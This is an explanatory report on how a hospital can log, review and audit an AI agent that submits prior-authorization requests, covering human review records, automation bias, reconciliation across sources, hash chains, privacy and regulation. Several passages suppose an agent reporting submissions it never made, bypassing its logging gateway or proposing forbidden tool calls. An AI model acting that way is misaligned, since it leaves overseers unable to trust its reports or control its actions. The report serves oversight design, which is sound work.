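Suppose the agent had been in approval mode when it prepared patient 4417's request, and an employee had reviewed it. The review fields might read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Screen layout 12: agent's summary, completed form, criteria version 6, links to three notes |
| Sources opened | Physiotherapy note, 09:21:10 to 09:21:48 |
| Time | Proposal appeared at 09:20:55; reviewer decided at 09:22:30; window active for 88 seconds |
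| Judgment before seeing the proposal | Not requested for this case |
| Verdict | Approved |
| Edits | None |
| Reason | Not required for an approval |
| Reviewer | R-03, authorization specialist, trained in imaging requests |
| Workload | 31 reviews in the previous two hours; 14 requests waiting |

This reviewer opened the right note and confirmed the physiotherapy dates, but the screen showed the old version of the insurer's criteria. Without the first row, an investigator might blame the reviewer for a fault in the hospital's copy of the rules. A TechTarget article on AI-supported decisions recommends recording both the available evidence and what the human reviewer "actually saw". The hospital can save the data shown and the version of the screen layout instead of a picture of every screen. The layout version matters because Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that a colored rating can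 change how well people review.

The log should record whether the reviewer opened the source documents, because a reviewer can't tell from the agent's summary alone what the agent left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a planted-error study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, and another study in which clinicians who had the source document alongside caught 50.4%. The tasks differed, so the source document may not explain the whole gap. Even with the source, clinicians missed about half the omissions, so the hospital shouldn't treat an opened document as proof of a thorough check.

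Review time is even weaker evidence. A very short time can rule out a proper review, since nobody can check a form against several notes in four seconds, but a long time can't confirm one, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports that, across 260 simulated consultations held by 13 Spanish physicians, the length of a consultation did not independently predict whether the diagnosis was right.

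The hospital should keep the text from before and after each edit, since any measure of an edit's size loses information. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly use message length and edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. By edit distance, rewriting a greeting is a larger change than replacing "five weeks" with "six weeks", even though only the change in weeks could decide the request. The record should therefore also show which fields of the form changed.

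The reviewer's role shows whether they were able to check the proposal. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one physician assumed that AI notes were accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak. An authorization specialist may likewise be unable to check a chemotherapy request. A hospital could copy Cusacovich and colleagues' definition of workload, which is the number of cases the same person completed in the previous two hours.

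### Coded reasons for overrides

An override occurs when a person rejects or changes what the agent proposed, but it doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. The physician may have cancelled the order in the meantime, or the reviewer may prefer different wording. If the hospital counts every override as an agent error, it will overestimate the error rate, and staff will have trouble telling what to fix.

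Existing studies offer starting points for a list of reasons. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, has the treating physician sort errors in AI drafts into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, contradictions and statements that the source documents don't support. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. These lists are for documents, however. A list for prior authorization also has to cover wrong actions and cases in which the agent made no mistake:

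| Code | Example | Agent error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Form gives the wrong start date for physiotherapy | Yes |
| Missing evidence | Agent left out a note that was in the chart | Yes |
| Wrong rule | Agent applied the criteria for a different scan | Usually |
| Wrong option | Agent should have escalated the case | Yes |
| Situation changed | Physician cancelled the order after the agent read it | No |
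| Preference | Reviewer rewrote a correct sentence | No |
| Other | Reviewer explains in a comment | Unknown |

"Wrong rule" usually indicates an error by the agent, but the hospital may have supplied an outdated rule, as it did with patient 4417. Someone should regularly read the comments under "other" and add a code when the same explanation keeps appearing.

Asking reviewers for reasons can change their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection opens a form with eight questions, some reviewers will approve requests they have doubts about. One reason code and an optional comment should be enough at the time of the decision, and staff can ask for details later. The hospital could also make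 approval slightly slower, for example by asking the reviewer to select the document that supports the request.

### Telling agreement from inattention

Even a complete set of review fields can't show whether the reviewer would have reached the same decision alone. In a simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, the software generated suggestions for every consultation but showed them to physicians in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where it was visible and in 19 of 47 where it was hidden. Many of the 29 matches therefore probably weren't due to automation bias, because the physicians would have made the same mistake anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 37, so the study can't establish how much the display contributed. Physicians with the assistant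 were more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their three answers. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

Asking for the reviewer's decision before showing the agent's can separate the two explanations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a proposal to measure the bias by counting the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgment for a wrong output. Counting them is possible only if the software saves the first judgment. For a prior-authorization request, the reviewer would read the chart and the criteria, then choose whether to submit, ask for a document or escalate. Only then would the reviewer see the agent's proposal.

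*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. If a hospital uses this order for every case, its reviewers may therefore reject some of the agent's good advice as well as the bad.

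Deciding before they saw the AI's answer took the radiologists no extra time. This probably won't hold for prior authorization, because a radiologist has to read the X-ray either way, whereas an authorization specialist would have to search the chart instead of checking a finished form. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgment first in every case where an AI assists with a diagnosis. But for routine authorizations, having specialists decide first in a random sample of cases would give the hospital most of the information with much less work.

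The alternative is blinded second review, in which the software sends a sample of requests, after the first reviewer has approved them, to another qualified person who sees neither the agent's proposal nor the first reviewer's verdict. This doesn't slow the queue, and the first reviewer doesn't know which cases are in the sample. If the second reviewer disagrees with the agent, a third person should settle the case, since the second reviewer can also be wrong. Amoei and colleagues likewise send disagreements between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician.

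Both methods miss cases where two people, or a person and an agent, agree but are both wrong. A second reviewer using the old four-week rule would also have approved patient 4417's request. The second reviewer should therefore take the criteria directly from the insurer.

Amoei and colleagues show how to look for such shared errors. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% of 7.5% of 1,000). Both are wrong in 15, about twice as many, so the two tend to fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a site could reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. That test needs a very large audit. They calculate that a pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000.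 The fictional hospital would need 25 months to collect 20,000 submissions, though it could estimate how many approved requests are wrong much sooner.

### How 98% approval can hide an 8% error rate

Suppose staff approve 784 of the 800 requests in one month and reject 16. The approval rate is 98%, and a manager might conclude that the agent is wrong 2% of the time.

The hospital then sends a random quarter of the approved requests, 196 cases, to blinded second review. After a third person has settled the disagreements, 12 turn out to be wrong. Because the sample is one in four, each of these errors stands for about four among all the approved requests:

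| Staff verdict | Requests | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 16 | 16 |
| Approved | 784 | about 48 |
| Total | 800 | about 64 |

The agent's error rate is therefore about 8%, four times the 2% implied by the approval rate, and staff caught only a quarter of the errors. The estimate is rough because the sample contained just 12 errors. The 95% confidence interval for errors among the approved requests is about 28 to 82, which puts the agent's overall error rate between 5.5% and 12%, still well above 2%. The calculation also assumes that all 16 rejections were right, so the hospital should send some of those to second review as well.

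The review fields can help explain the missed errors. Suppose staff approved 500 of the 784 requests in under ten seconds without opening a source document. About 125 of these would be in the sample. If they contained 10 of the 12 errors, the error rate would be 8% for the quick approvals and about 3% for the other 71 requests in the sample. This suggests that reviewers miss errors because they don't open the source documents, but with so few errors the difference could be chance. The hospital would need a few more months of data before concluding that the quick approvals were the cause.

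A gap of this size is plausible. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes and the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that result, and some of the extra errors may be false alarms.

The hospital in this example is also paying people to read 800 requests a month for a small improvement. About 6% of the approved requests still contained an error, compared with 8% if nobody had reviewed them. The hospital could reasonably redesign the review or replace it with something better, but it can't use the 98% as evidence that the agent is ready to work alone.

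### When review data becomes staff surveillance

Reviewers may object to these records, with good reason. A log that shows whether someone opened a physiotherapy note also shows how fast they work and when they leave their desk. A manager could use it to rank employees or set a quota, even though the hospital kept it to evaluate the agent.

Such a ranking would also be unfair, because reviewers don't choose how many requests arrive, which cases they get or how the screen looks. Someone who approves requests quickly may be careless, or may be experienced and have easy cases.

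Monitoring reviewers could also make the data unreliable. If they believe that short reviews count against them, they can leave every document open for a minute without reading it. If they believe that overrides count in their favor, they can make trivial edits. The hospital would then have good review figures but couldn't tell from them whether anyone was checking the requests.

Several safeguards can reduce the risk. Before collecting anything, the hospital can write down what the data are for and rule out their use for pay, quotas or discipline. Analysts can work with codes such as R-03 instead of names, while someone outside the reviewers' line of management keeps the list that links the two. Reports can compare screen layouts, types of request and levels of workload instead of individuals. The hospital can limit the collection of detailed click data to set periods, such as the months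 before a decision about autonomy, and delete the data once it has calculated the results. Reviewers should be able to see their own data and help to interpret them, since they know why a certain kind of request takes four seconds to review.

These measures work less well in a small office. If five people review all the requests, everyone will soon know who R-03 is, and an average for the night shift may cover only one person. The hospital could collect less timing data there and rely more on blinded second review, which measures errors directly and doesn't require a record of every click.

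Second review can still reveal that one person misses far more errors than the others. A promise never to act on this would put patients at risk, so the hospital should agree on an exception with staff in advance. The exception might apply only when a second reviewer has confirmed a pattern of serious errors from the charts. Timing alone would not be enough. The hospital could then start by checking that person's workload, training and screen. The conventional audit log already identifies each user by name, so the hospital can investigate suspected misconduct without using the review data.

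## How to capture complete records and detect changes to them

These fields are useful only if the hospital has a record of every decision and can tell whether anyone has changed a record since it was made. A missing record is harder to notice than a changed one because nothing in the log shows that it is missing. The hospital can find the gap only by comparing the log with another source, so it has to record each action in more than one place.

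### Three places to capture an action

The agent's own software can report each step as it happens, and only this source contains the options the agent considered and its confidence in them. But the reports are complete only if programmers make every part of the software send them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* examined ZeroClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, and found that 68 of its 200 source files bypass the standard component for reporting events and write to the general program log instead. An analyst who relied on the structured events would miss those messages. The paper also found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. A commercial product may report more completely, but a hospital can't tell from the agent's reports alone.

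The second place is a gateway, software that the agent's tool calls have to pass through. *Agent-Native Applications* describes one that logs each call with its parameters and the decision to allow or refuse it. Logging the refusals is valuable because refused calls never reach the receiving system, so it can't record them. In one test of a small prototype, the researchers showed agents tools that the agents had no permission to use. Across three scenarios, the agents proposed 187 forbidden actions, and the gateway refused them all.

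However, a gateway records only what passes through it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article about an open-source telemetry standard, notes that a gateway misses an agent's planning, any tools that run inside the agent's own software, and calls that take another route. This admission is credible because the article's publisher, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway. A hospital can force calls to the insurer's portal through the gateway by storing the portal's password only there. ClinGuard similarly prevents its agent from executing anything itself. But the hospital may be unable to impose such limits on an agent that an EHR vendor runs inside its own product. Vendors also restrict which outside software may write to the chart, and Wu and colleagues have specified but not built the connector that would write to a commercial EHR.

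The third place is the system that receives the action, such as the insurer's portal or the pharmacy. Its records are the best evidence that an action took effect, because the agent can't write them. They don't show why the agent acted, and they omit requests that never arrived.

Comparing all three sources can locate a fault that one source would hide:

| Agent's report | Gateway | Insurer's portal | Likely explanation |
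|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Call sent | Received | The request arrived |
| Submitted | No call | Nothing | The agent reported a step that it never took |
| Submitted | Call sent | Nothing | The portal lost or rejected the form |
| Nothing | Call sent | Received | The agent's reporting failed |
| Nothing | Nothing | Received | An employee submitted the form, or the agent bypassed the gateway |

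A hospital that can't obtain all three sources should reconcile at least two that are unlikely to fail together. If one vendor runs both the agent and the gateway, a single faulty update could stop both from recording, so the second source should be the receiving system. For the fictional hospital, the agent's reports and the portal's list of submissions would be a reasonable minimum. Adding the gateway's records would show whether a missing request failed before or after it left the hospital.

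Some differences between the message the agent composed and the one the insurer received are legitimate. The gateway in *Agent-Native Applications* can edit a message before sending it, for example to remove confidential details. The gateway should log both versions.

### One identifier from the order to the answer

To compare these sources, software has to recognize which entries belong to the same request. The hospital therefore needs an identifier that is passed from system to system with each request. The patient and the time aren't enough to match entries, because a patient may have two requests on the same day and the clocks of different systems may disagree.

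The hospital's software should create the identifier when the physician signs the order, before the agent starts, so that the order has one even if the agent crashes immediately. W3C Trace Context, a common web standard, defines how to pass the identifier between programs. Each call carries a header with a 32-character identifier for the whole trace and a 16-character identifier for the step that made the call. The receiving software copies the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step, and records the caller's step as its parent. An analyst can use these links to rebuild the sequence of steps, even when several ran at once.

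Suppose the authorization agent asks another vendor's agent to summarize the physiotherapy notes. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends that the agent making the request record the handoff and the agent receiving it record its own steps under its own name. If the data doesn't name the second agent, Honeycomb displays its steps as "Unknown". Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Wang describes draft conventions for passing the trace identifier through it. Not every MCP product follows them yet, so the hospital should send a test request and check that the identifier reaches the receiving system.

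A vendor's server may also replace the hospital's identifier with its own request number. The gateway can deal with this by storing the two together.

FHIR allows software to send the EHR a request identifier in the X-Request-Id header, which the EHR can copy into its audit log. If the EHR doesn't store the identifier, staff have to match entries by account, patient and time, which is much easier if the agent has its own account. An insurer's portal may not accept such headers. In that case, the agent can enter the task number in the form's reference field, if there is one, and save the receipt number that the portal returns.

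Each record needs a task number even if it has a trace identifier. The record of patient 4417's resubmission, PA-21102, also has to name the first task, PA-20817, so that an analyst can connect the refusal with the later approval.

Tracing software can also leave out records because engineers often set it to keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling is sensible for measuring a website's speed, but the hospital should turn it off for the agent's decisions.

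### Standards for the records

In FHIR, an AuditEvent describes something that happened, such as an account opening a note. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, including who or what created it and from which sources. For patient 4417, an AuditEvent could record that PA-AGENT read the physiotherapy note, and a Provenance record could link the finished form to that note and to the physician's order.

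HL7, which publishes FHIR, classed both as "trial use" in release 5, from 2023, so later releases may change them in incompatible ways. It has also drafted a release 6. US certification rules for EHRs refer to the older release 4, in which software has to put the patient in AuditEvent's general list of the things involved. Release 5 added separate fields for the patient and for the order behind the event. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor which release the EHR uses and which of these fields it fills in.

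OpenTelemetry, which Wang describes, publishes common names and formats for telemetry from any industry. Its conventions for generative AI define a "span", a record of one step and when it started and ended, for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name and version, the model the software requested, and the model that answered, which may be a more specific version.

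These conventions are less settled than FHIR. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in all five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for only the new name would miss every record from before the change. Version 1.42.0 moved the AI conventions into a separate repository, which OpenTelemetry says also covers MCP. According to Wang, that repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August 2026. Wang recommends using the conventions anyway, but keeping to one version and testing what the software emits.

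| Standard | Use for patient 4417's request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR AuditEvent | PA-AGENT read the physiotherapy note | Trial use in release 5 |
| FHIR Provenance | The form came from the order and the note | Trial use in release 5 |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | The model, the tools called and the duration of each step | Development; no official release by 21 August 2026 |

None of the three replaces the decision record. In OpenTelemetry, the model's input text is an optional field, so a default installation will probably omit it. The hospital also has to add its own fields for the insurer's criteria, the autonomy level and closure. It could reasonably use OpenTelemetry to record the technical steps and FHIR to record access to the chart, with the task number in both.

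### How a hash chain reveals an edit

Once the records exist, the hospital has to be able to detect changes to them. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. If H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, the fingerprint of entry n is:

fingerprint(n) = H(content of entry n, together with fingerprint(n − 1))

Three entries from the fictional hospital's log might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

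| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA-20817 submitted | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | PA-20818 escalated | 3fa9 | c071 |
| 3 | PA-20819 submitted | c071 | 58de |

Suppose someone changes entry 1 from "submitted" to "escalated". An auditor who recalculates its fingerprint now gets 91b4, but entry 2 still contains 3fa9. The mismatch shows that someone altered the log. To hide the edit, the person would have to put 91b4 into entry 2, which would change entry 2's fingerprint and break the link to entry 3. They would then have to update every later entry in the same way.

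Checking a chain is fast. Wu and colleagues verified 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds on one workstation, not including the time needed to fetch entries from slower storage. If the fictional hospital wrote ten entries for each of its 1,000 monthly requests, it would take ten months to produce that many, so it could easily check the whole chain every night.

This speed also helps anyone who wants to falsify the log. Rewriting the chain requires much the same calculations as checking it, so an administrator with full access could probably replace all 100,000 entries in seconds. The new chain would be internally consistent, so an auditor who had only that copy would find nothing wrong. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

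ClinGuard adds a digital signature to every entry, so a forger also needs the secret key that produces the signatures. This helps only if the people who administer the log don't control the key. Signing each entry also can't reveal that someone has deleted entries from the end of the log.

### Outside witnesses and write-once storage

Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a witness outside the operating team's control. The witness could be another organization, or perhaps an internal audit office whose copy the IT staff can't change. It receives only the fingerprint and the time, not patient data. If someone later rewrites or deletes an entry from before that time, the log will no longer contain a fingerprint that matches the witness's copy.

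Entries are protected only once their fingerprint reaches the witness. If the hospital sends one at midnight, an administrator can rewrite that day's entries undetected until then. Sending one every hour shortens that period to an hour at most and takes almost no extra resources.

A witness can prove that the log has changed but can't restore the original, so Wu and colleagues require write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering or deleting a file before a date the hospital sets. They also want a read-only copy for institutional oversight. Auditors still need the witness's fingerprint, which would reveal whether an administrator had given them a false log built elsewhere.

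A blockchain, in which several organizations hold copies of the log and agree on each new entry, would be excessive for one hospital. Wu and colleagues argue that it would add cost without a stronger guarantee. They consider it relevant only when the parties have no common administrator, such as a hospital and an insurer. Even then, the hospital and insurer could start by exchanging fingerprints of their logs every day.

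None of these methods can show that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent reports "submitted" for a form it never sent, the chain will preserve the false report. An action the software never logged leaves no break in the chain.

### When the software can't write to the log

The hospital has to decide in advance whether the agent should halt or continue when it can't write to the log, for example because a disk is full or the network connection has failed. ClinGuard authorizes no action that would change anything while it can't write to its log. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital then depends on the log being available and needs a contingency plan.

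For the fictional hospital, 800 submissions a month come to about 36 per working day, so a four-hour failure would affect roughly 18. If the agent halts and an employee needs 20 minutes for each request, the failure adds six hours of staff work. A routine scan can usually wait until the afternoon, but a request for urgent chemotherapy may not be able to. The disruption also depends on whether the hospital still has enough staff who know how to submit a request, so it could grow over the years if the office shrinks because the agent does the work.

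If the agent continues, patients don't wait, but the hospital can't explain 18 submissions. Whatever stopped the log may also have interrupted the agent's access to notes or criteria, so the unrecorded decisions could have more errors than usual. An error rate calculated from the remaining records would then be too low.

As a compromise, the gateway can save entries temporarily on a separate disk and add them to the chain later. This works for short failures, but someone could alter the temporary file before it reaches the chain, or a crash could destroy it. The hospital should set a limit, such as 30 minutes, after which the agent halts. It could allow a longer limit for status checks, which change nothing. For submissions and prescriptions, halting and sending the work to staff is the better default, because the hospital can't withdraw one it doesn't know about.

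The software should also write the start entry for each action before it acts. If the log then fails before the software can add the result, staff will know to check the portal before they send the form again.

### Comparing the log with what insurers received

The fictional hospital can test whether its log is complete by asking its insurers for a list of all requests they received from it in March, or by downloading the lists from their portals. It needs the individual requests with their reference numbers, since totals can hide errors that cancel out. The lists should also cover a few days before and after March, because an insurer may date a request from the evening of 31 March as 1 April.

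Suppose the hospital's log contains 800 submissions and the insurers' lists contain 800 requests. The totals agree, but matching the reference numbers gives a different picture:

| Where the request appears | Requests | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 791 | The records match |
| Hospital's log only | 9 | The portal timed out and the insurer never received the form |
| Insurers' lists only | 5 | Employees submitted the forms by hand through the agent's portal account |
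| Insurers' lists only | 4 | The agent submitted them while the log was unavailable |

The nine lost forms are the most urgent, because the patients won't get an answer until the forms are resent. The log is complete for these cases, but its "submitted" status is wrong. In future, a case should be closed only when the portal has issued a receipt. The five manual submissions aren't a fault in the agent's log, although they would be easier to recognize if employees had their own portal accounts.

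Only the last four are failures of recording. Insurers received 795 requests from the agent, and the log contains 791 of them, or 99.5%. Although that percentage is high, staff should use the insurers' copies to review all four missing cases, because they come from the same failure. If the hospital had configured the agent to halt when recording fails, then the halt didn't work either.

A single request that nobody can explain would be more worrying than these four. The agent might be reaching the portal without going through the gateway, or someone else might be using its password. The hospital should stop the agent's unreviewed submissions until it finds the cause.

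A gap can also have an innocent explanation. In Wu and colleagues' load tests, one ledger contained 749 transactions, but the performance analysis included only 674. The other 75 were warm-up runs and transactions still in progress when a measurement period ended. The hospital should list such exclusions before comparing the counts, or staff may be tempted to explain away every gap.

To check the 200 requests that the agent escalated, the hospital can compare the escalations in the agent's log with the authorization staff's work queue. The insurers' lists can't be used for this because the agent didn't submit those requests to insurers. If an escalation appears in the log but not in the queue, the agent handed over a case that nobody received.

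## Privacy, retention and legal duties

The full record of patient 4417's request contains a scan order, three clinical notes and a list of medications, all copied from the chart. These copies help staff find the cause of the refusal, but they also let anyone who can open the decision log read the patient's notes without opening the chart. At 1,000 requests a month, the fictional hospital would hold copies for 72,000 requests after six years.

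The hospital can't fully resolve this conflict, because the text that explains a decision is usually patient data. It can reduce the risk to patients, but most ways of doing so make later analysis harder.

### What each remedy does to later analysis

Storing pointers instead of copies leaves the text in the EHR, behind access controls that the hospital already maintains. But pointers depend on the EHR to keep old versions, and they may stop working when the hospital changes its EHR vendor. The hash stored with a pointer can also reveal data. Someone who has the hash of a date of birth can hash all roughly 36,500 dates in a century and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, prevents this.

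Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details before the software stores the text. Analysts rarely need a patient's name to judge whether the agent applied a rule correctly, but they often need dates. US privacy rules allow two methods for de-identifying data, and one of them removes everything but the year from dates related to the patient. It would delete "27 January" from the physiotherapy note, and nobody could then tell that the patient had completed five weeks instead of six.

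The software could instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the five-week interval. However, an analyst could no longer tell whether the agent sent the request before or after the insurer's criteria changed on 1 March. Before shifting the dates, the software would have to look up and save the version of the criteria in force when the agent sent the request. An analyst also can't reproduce a decision exactly from redacted text, because the model's input would be different.

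Separate access rights limit who can read the text in a log without removing any data. Analysts can work with coded fields, such as versions, verdicts and times, while the software encrypts the text and stores it elsewhere. An investigator who needs the text requests it for a particular task, and the system logs the request. This slows investigations, and it won't protect patients from an attacker who obtains the encryption key.

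Under tiered retention, the hospital deletes the text after a set period and keeps the coded fields for longer. The period should depend on how long after a decision questions about it can arise. An insurer may refuse a request within a week, but an appeal can come months later and a lawsuit years later. Once the text is deleted, nobody can re-run the decision or judge it again, so reviewers should judge any sampled cases before then and save their verdicts.

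Exceptions to the deletion schedule can distort later results. In the invented month with 800 submissions, staff and second reviewers identified 28 wrong requests. If the hospital keeps the text of those 28 and a random 5% of the other 772 (about 39), it will have about 67 requests. An analyst who treats these as typical will conclude that at least 42% were wrong, although the agent's error rate was about 8%. Each record should therefore include the reason the hospital kept it.

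Deleting patient text from an entry in a hash chain breaks the chain. If the ledger stores hashes and references instead of the text, as ClinGuard's does, the hospital can delete the text on schedule and still prove that the record existed.

### What HIPAA requires

In the United States, the main rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health-privacy law. They apply to hospitals and to vendors that handle patient data for them. The audit-control standard, in the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use" electronic patient data. It doesn't specify which events or fields to record, or how long to keep the records.

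The requirement to "examine" means that a hospital that records everything but reads none of it would not comply. *OCR Puts Audit Controls on the Front Burner* (Hindmand, 2017) describes a related duty to review audit logs regularly.

A decision log that identifies patients is a system that contains patient data, even if it holds no clinical notes. The hospital therefore has to control access to the log, give each user a unique identifier, protect its contents from improper alteration and record who opens it.

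The eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* requires hospitals to keep their security policies for six years from the date each was created or last in effect, whichever is later. If a policy on the agent's access to charts applies from January 2026 to January 2028, the hospital must keep it until January 2034. The same period applies to records of any action, activity or assessment that the security rules require the hospital to document.

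It is debatable whether the six-year retention rule covers the audit log itself, because the audit-control standard requires a mechanism that records activity but doesn't explicitly require the hospital to document that activity. Keeping a conventional audit log for six years is a cautious choice, but the rule is a weaker reason to keep the full text of every prompt for that long.

HIPAA doesn't set a retention period for medical records, but states do. HIPAA Journal's examples range from at least five years in Nevada to eleven years after discharge for hospitals in North Carolina. Hospitals in North Carolina must also keep a child's records until the patient turns 30. If a hospital treats a decision record as part of the medical record, the state's retention period may apply to it.

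Stricter HIPAA security rules have been pending since January 2025. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) reports a delay until July 2027 or later. The association also objects that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming those standards.

### What changed in EHR certification

As described earlier, certification rules require an EHR to keep an audit log and be able to detect changes to it. These rules apply to the EHR software, so they don't automatically cover an agent that a hospital buys separately.

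ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the criteria for auditable events and audit reports among those it would remove. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports the American Hospital Association's objection that removing all 13 privacy and security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to hospitals.

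ONC kept these criteria in the final rule, published on 28 October 2026. However, it plans to reconsider its approach to them in future rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). A hospital that depends on its EHR's audit log should therefore also require the log in its contract.

From 28 December 2026, the final rule no longer requires certified software to support "source attributes", which work like a model card and describe how a predictive tool was designed and tested. It also drops the related risk-management requirements. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with this information. That may be true, but people choosing a product or investigating an error need it more than a clinician seeing patients does. The change has little effect on reconstructing individual decisions,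 because a general description of a model can't explain why it produced a particular result.

According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the capabilities removed from the requirements will probably now depend on contracts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets explicit logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification.

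Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, such as hospitals. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health care, and the 2028 date to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. An agent that only prepares a hospital's requests to an insurer may not belong to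 either group.

Keeping logs for six months would be too short for many disputes. If a patient's request was made in March, the hospital could delete the log in September, while the patient was still appealing. But EU data protection law allows a hospital to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, so it must justify keeping logs for longer.

A hospital could comply with all of these rules and still be unable to explain why the insurer refused patient 4417's request:

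| Content | US federal rules | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the chart | User, patient, time and type of activity | Not specified | The same, plus a task number |
| Text the agent read | Not specified | Not specified for health care | A copy, or a pointer to a fixed version |
| Versions | Not specified | Events that help to identify substantial modifications | Model, prompt, thresholds and criteria for every decision |
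| Human review | Not specified | Human oversight, but no record of each review | What the reviewer saw, opened and decided |
| Retention | Six years for required security documentation | At least six months | Until appeals and legal claims are over |

### Prompts, drafts and reasoning text as evidence

A hospital may decide that prompts and drafts aren't part of the medical record, but patients and courts may still be able to obtain them.

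HIPAA gives patients a right to see their "designated record set". Under section 164.501, this set includes medical and billing records and any other records a hospital uses to make decisions about individuals. Under a final rule from November 2026, the right covers this set but not everything in the EHR, according to the National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*.

For patient 4417, the form the agent sent to the insurer is almost certainly in the set. The text the agent read probably is too, because the agent used it to decide whether to submit the form. A draft from shadow mode is less likely to be in the set, since nobody acted on it. The vendor's summary of the agent's reasoning is harder to classify. It may be only an account written alongside the decision, but a reviewer in approval mode may have relied on it.

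The definition doesn't mention prompts or reasoning text, so the hospital should write down how it will classify them before a patient requests them. From 19 July 2027, the hospital will have 15 calendar days to answer a request instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days.

In a US federal lawsuit, the hospital's classification matters even less. The other side can demand any relevant material that isn't privileged, provided the demand is proportionate to the case.

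The families of two deceased members sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, and the case shows how far such demands can go. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes their claim that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of the plaintiffs' insurance agreements. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the insurer's terms stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

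UnitedHealth wanted to start with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the judge refused to split the process this way. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reported that the court granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories on 9 March 2026.

The judge's order to UnitedHealth covers how the algorithm works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). Hilton put the total at tens of thousands of documents from nearly a decade in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (2026).

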